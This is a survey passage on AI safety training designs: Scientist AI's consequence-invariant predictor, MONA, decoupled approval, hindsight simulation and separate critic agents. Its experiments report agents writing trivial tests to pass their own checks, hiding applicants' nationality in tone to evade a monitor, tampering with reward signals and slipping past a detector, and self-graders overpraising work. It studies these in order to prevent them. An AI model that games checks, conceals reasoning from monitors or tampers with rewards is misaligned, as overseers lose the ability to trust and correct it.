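A Predictor that ignored the effects of its answers would be wrong whenever people acted on them. Scientist AI therefore treats a released answer as an intervention, written do(answer = q), which can change the Predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. If the Predictor learns that a newspaper has forecast a bank run with 90% probability, it might infer that the bank is in trouble, since forecasters usually have reasons. Under do(answer = 90%), the forecast is 90% because somebody set it to 90%, so it is not evidence about the bank's finances, and the Predictor considers only how depositors will react.

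For each possible answer q, the Predictor then has one definite estimate of what would follow, and it never has to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. The scaffold makes that choice. It looks for self-consistent answers, which satisfy

q = Q(run | do(answer = q)).

In the newspaper example from Oesterheld and colleagues, these are 10%, 60% and 90%. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose by any explicit rule that people can audit. If the rule is to take the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm, the newspaper would publish 10%.

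Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule that picks the answer that commits to the least about the future, without considering the answer's consequences. If that means the most uncertain forecast, the newspaper would publish 60% and make a run six times as likely as it had to be. Heitzig, who wants oracles to report ranges, agrees that the problem of several self-consistent answers arises in the scaffold and not in the Predictor. He suggests giving the guardrail a range of harm estimates too. The scaffold would act on the highest estimate, and could defer a decision as well as release or withhold an answer.

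When no answer is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold pick the answer closest to the result it causes. In Hudson's hospital, that answer is again 70%, just low enough that the patient doesn't get the extra care. It misses the true risk by 20 points, while any higher forecast would lead to the care and miss by more than 50. The guardrail would not reject this answer, because the patient would also go without the care if the scaffold published no forecast. A conditional forecast avoids the problem.

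LawZero could teach the Predictor about interventions by setting up toy situations in which a forecast affects the outcome and including the results in the dataset. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering questions about interventions accurately is an open problem.

### The safety argument and its bound

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if its answers, after the guardrail has filtered them, raise the log-odds of H by more than a fixed limit compared with never answering. The Bayesian posterior supplies the probabilities for this comparison. Their argument has four premises:

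1. The Bayesian posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail.
2. Causing serious harm takes many coordinated errors, in which the Predictor repeatedly underestimates a risk.
3. Among untrained Predictors with the same training loss, very few make such a pattern of errors.
4. Training does not make the pattern much more common, because nothing in the training signal rewards it.

The theorem turns the last two premises into a number. It sorts all possible Predictors into narrow *loss bands*, so that those in one band fit the training target about equally well. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction in any band. Then, at every step of training,

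probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The bound holds because, within any band, the dangerous fraction is at most R_shell at the start of training and at most C_bad times its starting value during training. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

Invented numbers show how the two terms work together. If at most one untrained Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply the fraction by 100 million, the bound rises to one in ten. If it can multiply the fraction by a billion, the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the risk.

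### How strong are the premises?

The first premise depends on the data. If the dataset contains no sign of some hazard, the posterior will miss it, and the theorem will not cover the resulting harm, because the posterior also determines which Predictors are dangerous. Small risks can also add up. If each answer is allowed to raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the effects accumulate, 500 answers could raise the log-odds by 5, which multiplies the odds by almost 150. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold for single answers does not ensure that a long series of them is safe.

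The paper illustrates the second premise with a mental-health chatbot that the guardrail supervises. The harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users, which is assumed to take 100 misjudged replies per user. If 1% of Predictors made each error, independently of the others, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, but the number is this small only because the illustration does. A single false belief, such as that growing dependence on a chatbot is harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors at once. Such a systematic misreading counts as dangerous if it leads to the harm, so R_shell has to include it, and it could be far more common than 10,000 separate mistakes.

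Other harms require very few errors. For example, a user who wants to make a toxin may need only one answer. Bengio and colleagues limit the argument to harms that require either many errors or very large ones, so it might not cover an ordinary misjudgement in LawZero's example.

The third premise is hard to check because training ends in low-loss bands, where random weights almost never land. Nobody can measure R_shell there by drawing random networks and counting. Bengio and colleagues propose searching for dangerous Predictors among trained ones with similar loss. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not establish it.

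If only one training question in a million concerned harm, a Predictor could answer all of those questions wrongly and still have a low loss. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give questions about harm a minimum share of the total weight.

The safety argument depends most on the fourth premise. Bengio uses the game of Go to illustrate how rare goal-directed behaviour is. If one move in 100 is good enough and a player needs 100 such moves, random play wins with probability 10^−200. Yet rewarding wins during training has produced programs that beat the best human players. Training can make a behaviour normal even if it is extremely rare among random networks, so the safety argument requires that nothing in training work like the reward for winning.

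Consequence invariance removes the direct reward, but training might still favour dangerous Predictors by accident if they share a feature that training favours. Goal-directed thinking might be such a feature, because choosing which lines of reasoning to pursue could help a model predict well, and a habit of pursuing goals in thought might extend to its answers. Bengio and colleagues expect accidental effects to be modest, though nobody has measured the two quantities in their analysis. They expect the logarithm of C_bad to grow with the number of coordinated errors that the harm requires, and the rarity of dangerous Predictors to depend on the far larger number of questions a Predictor can answer.

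A weaker result holds without the fourth premise. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor converges to the posterior and is safe if the posterior is. But training always stops before the Predictor converges, so this result does not guarantee that a Predictor trained in practice is safe.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem covers one Predictor behind one guardrail. Bengio and colleagues do not extend it to agents built on top of the Predictor, or to several Predictors that interact. They also leave out deliberate misuse, questions designed to trick the Predictor, and errors caused by too little data or computing power.

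Contextualization only partly solves the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to get a model's answers to reflect its knowledge instead of what people would say. It lets users ask whether X is true instead of what somebody would write about X, but knowledge that the model cannot put into words may stay hidden. Bengio expects confident answers to be trustworthy given enough data and computing power, although the Predictor may return "unknown" for questions it could have settled.

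### Can a predictor plus a scaffold be an agent?

The Predictor and its scaffold may together form the kind of agent that the design is meant to avoid, just as a model that only rates chess moves becomes a chess player when a program plays whichever move it rates highest. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system can be an agent, but reply that its goals are then in program code that people can read and audit, rather than in learned weights.

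Rating moves also differs from trying to win. If the program started playing the lowest-rated move, a model with the goal of winning would reverse its ratings, but a pure predictor's ratings would stay the same. The operators of a pure predictor can therefore change what the system does by changing the scaffold. They still have to give the scaffold safe goals, and the theorem doesn't help with that.

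Earlier work suggests a practical difficulty with turning predictors into agents. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that use a predictor to determine what a successful player would do next and then do it. It describes a flaw called *predictor-policy incoherence*, in which the system chooses its present action as if a less competent player would make the later choices.

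Their example is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. The predictor has learned from players who choose at random. A quarter of all games start with a heart and win, while only an eighth consist of three diamonds. The predictor therefore correctly predicts that a winner started with a heart two thirds of the time, and a system that copies winners usually starts with a heart as well. The system would win every time if it started with a diamond, because it would then choose diamonds on the other two turns. The prediction is accurate for random players, but it doesn't hold for the system that uses it.

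Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the predictor on its own successful games removes the flaw. In the card game, each round of retraining doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, raising the chance from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. They also trained a small model on every possible game of tic-tac-toe and had it imitate winners against a random opponent. When it moved first, its average score (counting a win as 1 and a draw as 1/2) rose from 0.71 to 0.83 after two rounds of retraining on its own games.

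A related flaw is the *auto-suggestive delusion*, in which a predictor treats its own action as evidence of something only an expert would have known. A model trained on the trades of well-informed traders learns that profit follows buying, and then predicts a profit from its own uninformed purchases. Earlier work on this problem introduced the idea of treating a model's outputs as interventions, and Scientist AI uses it for the same purpose.

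Consequence invariance forbids retraining a model on the results of its own actions. A scaffold that asked the Predictor to imitate a successful agent would therefore keep the incoherence, and developers who wanted a more capable agent would be tempted to retrain it on those results anyway. The scaffold can avoid the incoherence by asking about whole plans, such as three diamonds in a row, instead of first moves, but the number of plans soon becomes very large, as it does with conditional forecasts.

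### The guardrail is the same predictor

If the Predictor underestimates a danger, the guardrail will let the answer through because of the same mistake. Asking a second copy would not help, since copies of a model share its errors. The theorem allows for this because its definition of a dangerous Predictor is one whose own harm estimates fail to stop the harm, so it does not assume that the guardrail is an independent check. The safety argument therefore depends on such Predictors being rare, which the guardrail does nothing to ensure.

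Fornasiere and colleagues add that the Explainer's written reasoning should make hidden goals easier to find, because a Predictor with such a goal would have to keep its stated reasons consistent with its false estimates over many questions. This is a reasonable expectation for reasoning that people can read, but it does not apply to what the model cannot express in words.

### Later training runs

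Consequence invariance applies within a training run. Once the run is over, developers may train a new Predictor on a larger dataset that includes what happened after deployment. The consequences of one Predictor's answers can therefore shape the next Predictor.

This is less dangerous than an ordinary feedback loop, because the new dataset records the old answers as events in the world, and the new Predictor is not rewarded for their effects. If a forecast of high profits attracted investors, the new Predictor can learn that such forecasts attract investors. Bengio and colleagues point out that a Predictor would not be rewarded in its own training run for manipulating future data.

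Selection between runs is harder to exclude. If customers prefer the Predictor whose forecasts come true most often, and LawZero reuses its settings for the next one, the next Predictor has been selected for its predecessor's accuracy in deployment, even though no single run broke the rule. Bengio and colleagues say that deployment outcomes must not shape the selection of future Predictors, but the theorem covers only what happens inside one run. Developers would have to follow this requirement in all their decisions, including which products to continue.

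### What LawZero had built by late 2026

Almost all the evidence for Scientist AI is still theoretical. Bengio and colleagues list the requirements that contextualization must meet but give no finished algorithm, and they leave experiments to future work. They suggest testing whether the Predictor answers consistently across paraphrases and translations, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "somebody said X". The design calls for training from scratch, but they think fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data could provide early evidence.

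In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed one experimental paper, which tests ordinary language models, not the Predictor. It reports that models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often identify which sentence they were reading when their internal activity was disturbed. Developers use one of these disturbances, dropout, during training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. That would matter for any design that relies on a model behaving the same way in training and in use.

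LawZero has grown quickly. In July 2026 it had about 40 staff and had not settled on a final product (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). Its immediate aim was a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models. That month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA to train and evaluate the core components. The governments of Canada and Germany later committed 300 million Canadian dollars (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that estimates the harm from other AI systems' actions and blocks actions whose estimated harm is above a threshold (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*).

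## Scoring the actor on forecast consequences instead of outcomes

Scientist AI shields the forecaster from the consequences of its own answers, but training can instead shield the actor from the consequences of its actions. The forecaster is then an *overseer*, either a person or a model, that predicts where each action is likely to lead and approves or disapproves of it. Training rewards the actor for that approval, whatever happens afterwards. The actor therefore gains nothing by rigging the outcome, but it can learn only plans whose merits the overseer can foresee.

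### MONA beside ordinary reinforcement learning

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a training method called *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. Training optimizes only one step ahead, while the overseer looks as far ahead as it can. The method targets multi-step *reward hacking*, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want, such as weakening a check and then passing it.

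Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action at step t with

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

which is its own reward plus all later rewards, discounted by γ. MONA credits it with

rₜ + Aₜ,

where Aₜ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The change to the training program is small. It runs a whole episode as usual, cuts the record into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward, and updates the actor on each step separately.

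Suppose the migration agent first writes the checks that the new database must pass and then does the migration, with a final reward equal to the share of checks passed. The overseer gives thorough checks an approval score of 0.8 and weak checks 0.7. The migration passes 60% of the thorough checks and all of the weak ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning that adds approval and final reward without discounting gives the weak checks 1.7 and the thorough ones 1.4. MONA scores the choice of checks on approval alone, so it favours the thorough ones. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the weak checks as a trick, as long as it rates them lower.

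Farquhar and colleagues use the path criterion for influence diagrams to prove that when a MONA agent acts, it can have an incentive to control the current state, its immediate reward and its approval, but no later state or reward. An ordinary agent can have an incentive to control later states and rewards too. The MONA agent still gains from making a bad action look good to the overseer, and from hacks that fit into one step, such as a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. MONA leaves both problems to other methods, and it cannot rule out long-term goals that a model acquired elsewhere.

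### Three experiments

In the first experiment, developers depend on the agent to define success. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model reads a programming problem and writes ten test cases. A fixed model rates whether the tests are valid and correct, but ignores whether they cover the problem. The agent then writes a program and earns the fraction of its own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for length. (The prompt tells the agent to act as a bad programmer, because the model already solved such problems too well for training to improve it.)

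After about 500 training steps, agents under ordinary reinforcement learning typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, one agent tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. These agents earned high rewards but did badly on separate, high-quality tests, where MONA agents did much better despite earning less reward. Both methods used the same ratings, so the difference came from whether the reward for the program was also used to train the choice of tests.

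The second experiment is about hidden messages. The agent summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then uses only the summary to decide whether to accept or reject the application. In the invented data, nationality always predicts the "correct" decision, while whether income exceeds expenses predicts it only 70% of the time. A correct decision scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

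MONA agents scored about that much. Ordinary agents scored higher and almost never triggered the monitor that penalised mentions of nationality. They had learned to describe an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and to base their decisions on the tone. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' did not. The penalty apparently did not cause the concealment. In one run the team accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the agent still hid it.

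In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole on a four-by-four grid. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box earns 1 point, so an agent that blocks the camera with a box can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the published data for neural-network agents, ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5% of episodes, while MONA ended with no hacking and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. MONA also removed the hack from an agent that began training with it, so the method does more than steer exploration away from bad strategies.

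These results are strong evidence about shortening the horizon but weaker evidence about forecasting. The approval in the two language-model experiments was a narrow rating of the first step, and in Camera Dropbox it came from a policy that already did the job perfectly. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the Camera Dropbox approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon length gave good performance without hacking.

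### How outcomes leak back into approval

An overseer could forecast an action's consequences by trying it out, but approval computed this way is still an end-state score. Farquhar and colleagues tested this method in the loan experiment. A frozen model made the decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision served as the approval. Training could no longer coordinate the agent with its own later step, but the agent learned to write in a tone that swayed the frozen model, and nationality again affected the decisions.

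Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest and most restrictive, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. In a looser version, the overseer estimates how useful the action is likely to be if the agent continues, without looking at what the agent then does. Using simulations depends more on outcomes, and running the real episode and rewarding the agent for the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

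Asking a more powerful forecaster is an intermediate option, but its greater accuracy can do harm. Suppose the overseer of the loan agent consults a prediction market about the reward. Traders may notice the gloomy tone and correctly predict a high reward without mentioning why. The overseer then approves the hack without understanding it. An accurate forecast of a flawed score has the same flaws as the score, so a developer who uses a strong predictor as an overseer has to ask it about the consequences people care about.

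Heath tested a learned approval signal, calculated as one small classifier's estimate of the probability of the intended behaviour minus another's estimate of the probability of the hack. The best run produced no hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The pilot was small, mostly with one run per setting, and its best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The result shows that a poor forecaster can make MONA useless, but leaves open whether longer training would have brought back the intended behaviour, the hacking or both.

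### Decoupled approval: asking about a different action

MONA assumes that the approval reaches the training program intact. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), addresses the case where the actor can tamper with the approval on its way there. At each step, the actor draws two actions independently from its current policy, carries out one, and asks the overseer about the other. Training then applies the overseer's answer only to the action that the actor asked about.

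Suppose an actor works half the time and tampers half the time. The overseer scores working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score received. If the actor gets feedback on the action it carries out, working earns 1 and tampering earns 10. With decoupling, when the overseer is asked about working, the score received is 1 or 11, depending on whether the actor is working or tampering at the time, and averages 6. When the overseer is asked about tampering, the score received is 0 or 10 and averages 5. Working therefore scores 1 point higher on average, as the overseer intended.

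The proof for the general case follows the same lines. Write k for the action asked about, δ(k) for its true approval and c for the corruption. The average update is

𝔼[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = 𝔼[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + 𝔼[c] · 𝔼[∇log π(k)],

where π(k) is the probability that the policy gives to k, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The last factor is zero for any policy, because probabilities always sum to 1, so the corruption drops out on average. The split into two terms works only because the actor drew the two actions independently. Uesato and colleagues note that counterfactual oracles rely on a similar trick, since no answer that people read is ever used as feedback.

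The method was tested in a three-dimensional game where the actor collects apples. The game stores each score as the distance between two blocks, and the actor can move the blocks. A network trained beforehand with access to the true rewards provided the approval.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
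| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

(The two approval rows are for policy-gradient versions. With Q-learning instead, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.) Most of the improvement came from training on approval one step at a time, rather than from decoupling. Actors trained this way tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but did not seek the blocks out.

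The proof requires the corruption to be the same whichever action the actor asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. If tampering adds 10 only to the answers to questions about tampering, then tampering scores on average 10 times the probability that the actor tampers, while working still scores 1. Decoupling therefore favours working only while the actor tampers less than 10% of the time. The overseer's job is also harder, because it must judge actions whose results it never sees.

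### Choosing the best forecast means choosing the largest error

Even an honest overseer that can't be tampered with makes mistakes. An actor that takes whichever action looks best will tend to take one that the forecaster has overrated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that this happens even when the estimate for every option is correct on average, so it doesn't depend on forecasters misleading a planner to improve their own scores.

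Suppose ten migration plans are equally good, and the forecaster's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The winner is simply the plan with the largest error. The average of the largest of n such errors is

∫ x · nφ(x)Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a single error is below x. For three plans this gives 0.85, for ten 1.54, for a hundred 2.51 and for a thousand 3.24. Each forecast taken alone is unbiased, but the forecast for the winner of ten is too high by about one and a half standard deviations.

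This is less severe when the plans really differ in value, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed when they corrected an error in their simulations. If the true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the plan with the highest forecast out of ten has a forecast about 2.18 above average and a true value about 1.09 above average. Choosing by forecast is then much better than choosing at random, although half of the forecast gain is error.

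Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting the estimates by Bayesian methods, which pull each one towards what was plausible beforehand. In the example just given, that means halving each forecast's distance from the average. The planner then has realistic expectations of the winning plan, but still chooses the same one. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, similarly separates correcting the winner's estimate from minimizing regret, and shows that the best correction depends on the aim.

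The adjustment can improve the choice of plan when the forecaster knows some plans better than others. Suppose ten familiar plans are each worth 1, and the forecaster rates them exactly. Ten novel plans are each worth 0, but their forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 1. A planner that picks the highest forecast chooses a worthless novel plan 82% of the time. If it halves the forecasts for the novel plans before choosing, that falls to 21%. Without such an adjustment, a planner that follows this simple rule can strongly favor the plans the forecaster understands least, even if the forecaster is honest.

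### Training against a fixed forecaster

Training could in principle cancel these errors if the overseer's mistakes were independent of one another, like slips caused by tiredness, because the actor would learn from the average of many judgements. With a hundred judgements of each of the ten equal plans, the error in each plan's average would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the plan rated highest would be overrated by only about 0.15 on average.

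A fixed forecaster makes the same mistake about the same plan every time, so the figure is still 1.54 after a hundred judgements. Training also gives the actor time to try far more plans, and each update makes the overrated ones more likely. The forecaster often misjudges features that many plans share, so the actor can reuse a successful exploit on other tasks. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists length among the features that learned reward models overvalue in language models' answers. As the actor changes, it also moves towards cases unlike those the forecaster learned from. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward signals in such cases as highly unreliable and easy to exploit.

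In an experiment by Uesato and colleagues, a tampering detector's accuracy on earlier agents was a poor guide to its accuracy on an agent trained against it. They trained a network to recognise tampering, then penalised an ordinary agent whenever the network flagged it. The network had caught every episode of tampering by a separate agent, but the agent trained against it learned to nudge both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

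If the actor exploits the forecaster's errors, one response is to limit how far training moves the actor, or to penalise plans in areas where the forecaster is unreliable. The survey recommends combining such limits with a better reward signal, because slower optimization does not make the forecaster more reliable. Another response is to keep correcting the forecaster with the results of the actor's plans. That would remove the errors the actor has found, but it would also make approval depend on outcomes again, which MONA is designed to avoid. MONA limits the actor to errors it can exploit within one step, but does not make those errors smaller.

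### Judging after simulated consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue for the opposite approach in *RLHS*. When people rate an assistant's advice immediately, they have to forecast how it will turn out, and the assistant's own words affect that forecast. Training on such ratings therefore rewards the assistant for raising false hopes. In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a model first simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens as a result, and the evaluator rates the advice only after seeing the simulated result.

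The simulation has to keep the assistant's claims separate from the facts. A false claim that a television has 8K resolution may persuade the simulated customer to buy it, but it must not give the simulated television 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues therefore exclude the conversation from the information the simulator uses to determine the facts. If the simulator is wrong about the product, the assistant's answer didn't cause the mistake, so the assistant has no incentive to lie in order to cause one.

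Their main experiment simulates a shop with three products whose features only the assistant can see. A customer gets a utility of 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks a required feature. For a suitable purchase, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger language model played the customers and evaluators and simulated the outcomes.

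A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters trained on immediate ratings reached an average satisfaction of 0.97, on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. Training on ratings given in hindsight instead resulted in lower satisfaction, 0.41, but higher utility, 0.18. When the assistant's own, weaker model served as the simulator, utility was still 0.12.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with two versions of a newer model, one trained on immediate ratings and the other trained with hindsight. At first, people gave the two versions almost the same satisfaction ratings, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After people learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. Average utility was −0.16 with the first version and 0.43 with the second, and the regret rates were 64% and 23%.

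Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattering or misleading an evaluator is a single-step hack, which they never claimed MONA would prevent, and that hindsight makes multi-step hacks possible again, as in their frozen loan model. The two experiments differ in what the outcome reveals. In the shop, a customer who sees the television knows at once whether it has the required feature, so the outcome is a better guide than the sales talk. In the loan data, the outcome rewards discrimination, and an evaluator who sees only that the decision was "correct" learns nothing about how the agent reached it.

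The choice therefore depends on whether the evaluator is better at recognising a bad result or a bad plan. Hindsight works well for short tasks with results that are easy to inspect. It works much less well for an agent that can arrange impressive results, especially over many steps. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes will need more elaborate simulation. A simulator is also a fixed forecaster, so long training against it can favour advice whose results it predicts too favourably.

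### The price in performance

In theory, MONA does not have to reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval equals the value of following that policy after the present action. If the approval instead equals the value of letting an expert take over after the present action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. The agent can therefore surpass its overseer, but its plans extend only about one step beyond what the overseer can evaluate.

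MONA gives up good plans that nobody understands in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo baffled top players with Move 37 in a game against Lee Sedol, and the move turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the better choice for Go because the rules define winning exactly. But when the score may be wrong, a baffling plan with a high score could be a discovery or a reward hack, and MONA discards both.

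The measured loss in performance varies with the quality of the forecast. With a well-trained approver, decoupled approval achieved about 7% less return than secure rewards. With Heath's weak approver, the agent lost most of its task performance. In the programming experiment, MONA improved performance, because the reward it gave up came from passing worthless tests. Hindsight simulation loses little performance when the simulation is good, but it lacks the protection that comes from keeping outcomes out of the actor's score.

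Developers can also compromise by letting the actor optimize over a few steps and relying on approval after that. In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons generally improved performance until the agent learned to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues changed the game so that blocking the camera required more boxes, longer horizons became safe. Outside a toy game, nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack takes, so developers would have to set the horizon by a cautious guess.

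## Separate critics in language-model agents

Developers who build agents from language models often separate acting from judging without specially training the models to do either. The scaffold calls a model to do the work, then makes a separate call to a critic that checks it. Developers usually add the critic because it catches some of the mistakes that the agent misses. Experience with these critics also shows how well current models can predict whether a piece of work will succeed. Approval-based training such as MONA depends on that ability, because the overseer has to predict what an action will lead to.

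### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026 Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic, described a scaffold in which three agents, all running the company's model Claude, build a web application over several hours. The *planner* expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. It leaves out detailed technical choices because a mistake in them would affect everything built afterwards. The *generator* writes the program one feature at a time, in stages called sprints, and the *evaluator* acts as the critic.

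Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the two agents revise the proposal until they agree on a written contract. One contract, for a level editor, had 27 criteria. The generator then writes the code, checks it and hands it over.

The evaluator tests the running application by clicking through it in a web browser, as a user would, and checking what it has stored in its database. It grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed minimum, the sprint fails and the generator gets a detailed account of what went wrong. *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, a summary of the project, lists some of the faults the evaluator found, including a drawing tool that was supposed to fill a rectangle with tiles but placed them only where the user's drag began and ended.

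Rajasekaran separated the roles because agents that graded their own work confidently praised it, even when it was obviously mediocre. Separation alone did not solve the problem, because in early runs the evaluator tested superficially, and when it did find real faults, it dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs for judgments he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before the grading seemed reasonable to him. He still found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

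In the main test, agents running Claude Opus 4.5 had to build a program for making retro video games. A single agent produced an editor that at first looked roughly as Rajasekaran expected, but it wasted much of the screen, and the games did not respond to the player. The three-agent scaffold produced a working game, although a wall too high to jump over blocked the level. Understanding Data's *Generator-Evaluator Harness Design* reports that the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the scaffold took six hours and cost $200. The scaffold cost over 20 times as much, but not all of that money paid for criticism, because the planner had turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints and the scaffold was building a much larger program.

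The evaluator became less useful when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and had the evaluator check the work only at the end. He found it unnecessary for tasks that the new model could do reliably alone, but it still helped with harder ones. In a four-hour run that cost $124 and built a music studio in the browser, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything. It was less help with the music, because Claude can't hear. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues more generally that scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model can't do that go out of date as models improve.

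### What a critic adds, and what it costs

A separate critic can be a low-cost model. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking the work of coding agents, using seven models. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line jobs, and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems in open-source software. Some designs told the agent to check its own work. Others gave the task and the agent's changes to a separate, low-cost model, which could run its own tests but not modify the work. The model's findings then went back to the agent.

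Separate critics raised average success by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified. They added 13% to 25% to the cost on Terminal-Bench and at most 4% on SWE-bench Verified. The best self-checking design, which rejected the agent's work and told it to continue, raised success by 6.0 and 6.2 points on the two benchmarks, but designs of this kind cost 48% to 76% more than no check. Using four critics instead of one raised success on Terminal-Bench by 3.1 points.

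In one task, an agent had to write a search pattern that finds dates in a log file. It tested the pattern only on cases it had thought of, then declared the job finished. The critic tried a line with the date before the network address, which the pattern missed, and the agent then fixed the pattern.

Critics also raise false alarms. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models that reviewed their own answers rejected 35% of the correct ones. Self-review did not significantly improve accuracy, but review by a model from another family did. The false alarms in self-review did little damage only because the models kept 15 of 18 correct answers they had rejected. They replaced the other three with wrong answers.

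A critic can also locate an error correctly but explain it wrongly. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), human experts checked the errors that critics flagged in customer-service and data-analysis work. The experts agreed with the best critic on the error's location roughly 88% of the time, but with its explanation only about 65% of the time. An agent that relies on the explanation may repair the wrong thing. The experts reviewed only what the critics had flagged, so these figures do not cover errors that the critics missed.

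### Forecasts before, during and after the work

A critic that passes or fails a piece of work makes a crude forecast of whether it will satisfy the user. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked for probabilities instead. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of harder software problems that require, on average, 107 changed lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. For each attempt, another agent running the same model estimated the probability of success, at different times and with different instructions:

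- *Before the work*, the forecaster could read the task and the existing code.
- *During the work*, it saw what the actor had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps.
- *After the work*, it saw the finished patch, which is the set of proposed code changes.
- *After the work, looking for bugs*, it saw the same patch, but its instructions told it to search for faults before giving an estimate.

The forecasters could only read files, so they could not settle the question by running the tests. Kaddour and colleagues measured how well the forecasts separated successes from failures with a *discrimination score* (the area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

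| Model and actual success rate | When it forecast | Average forecast | Discrimination (95% interval) | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.33 |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.40 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.65 |
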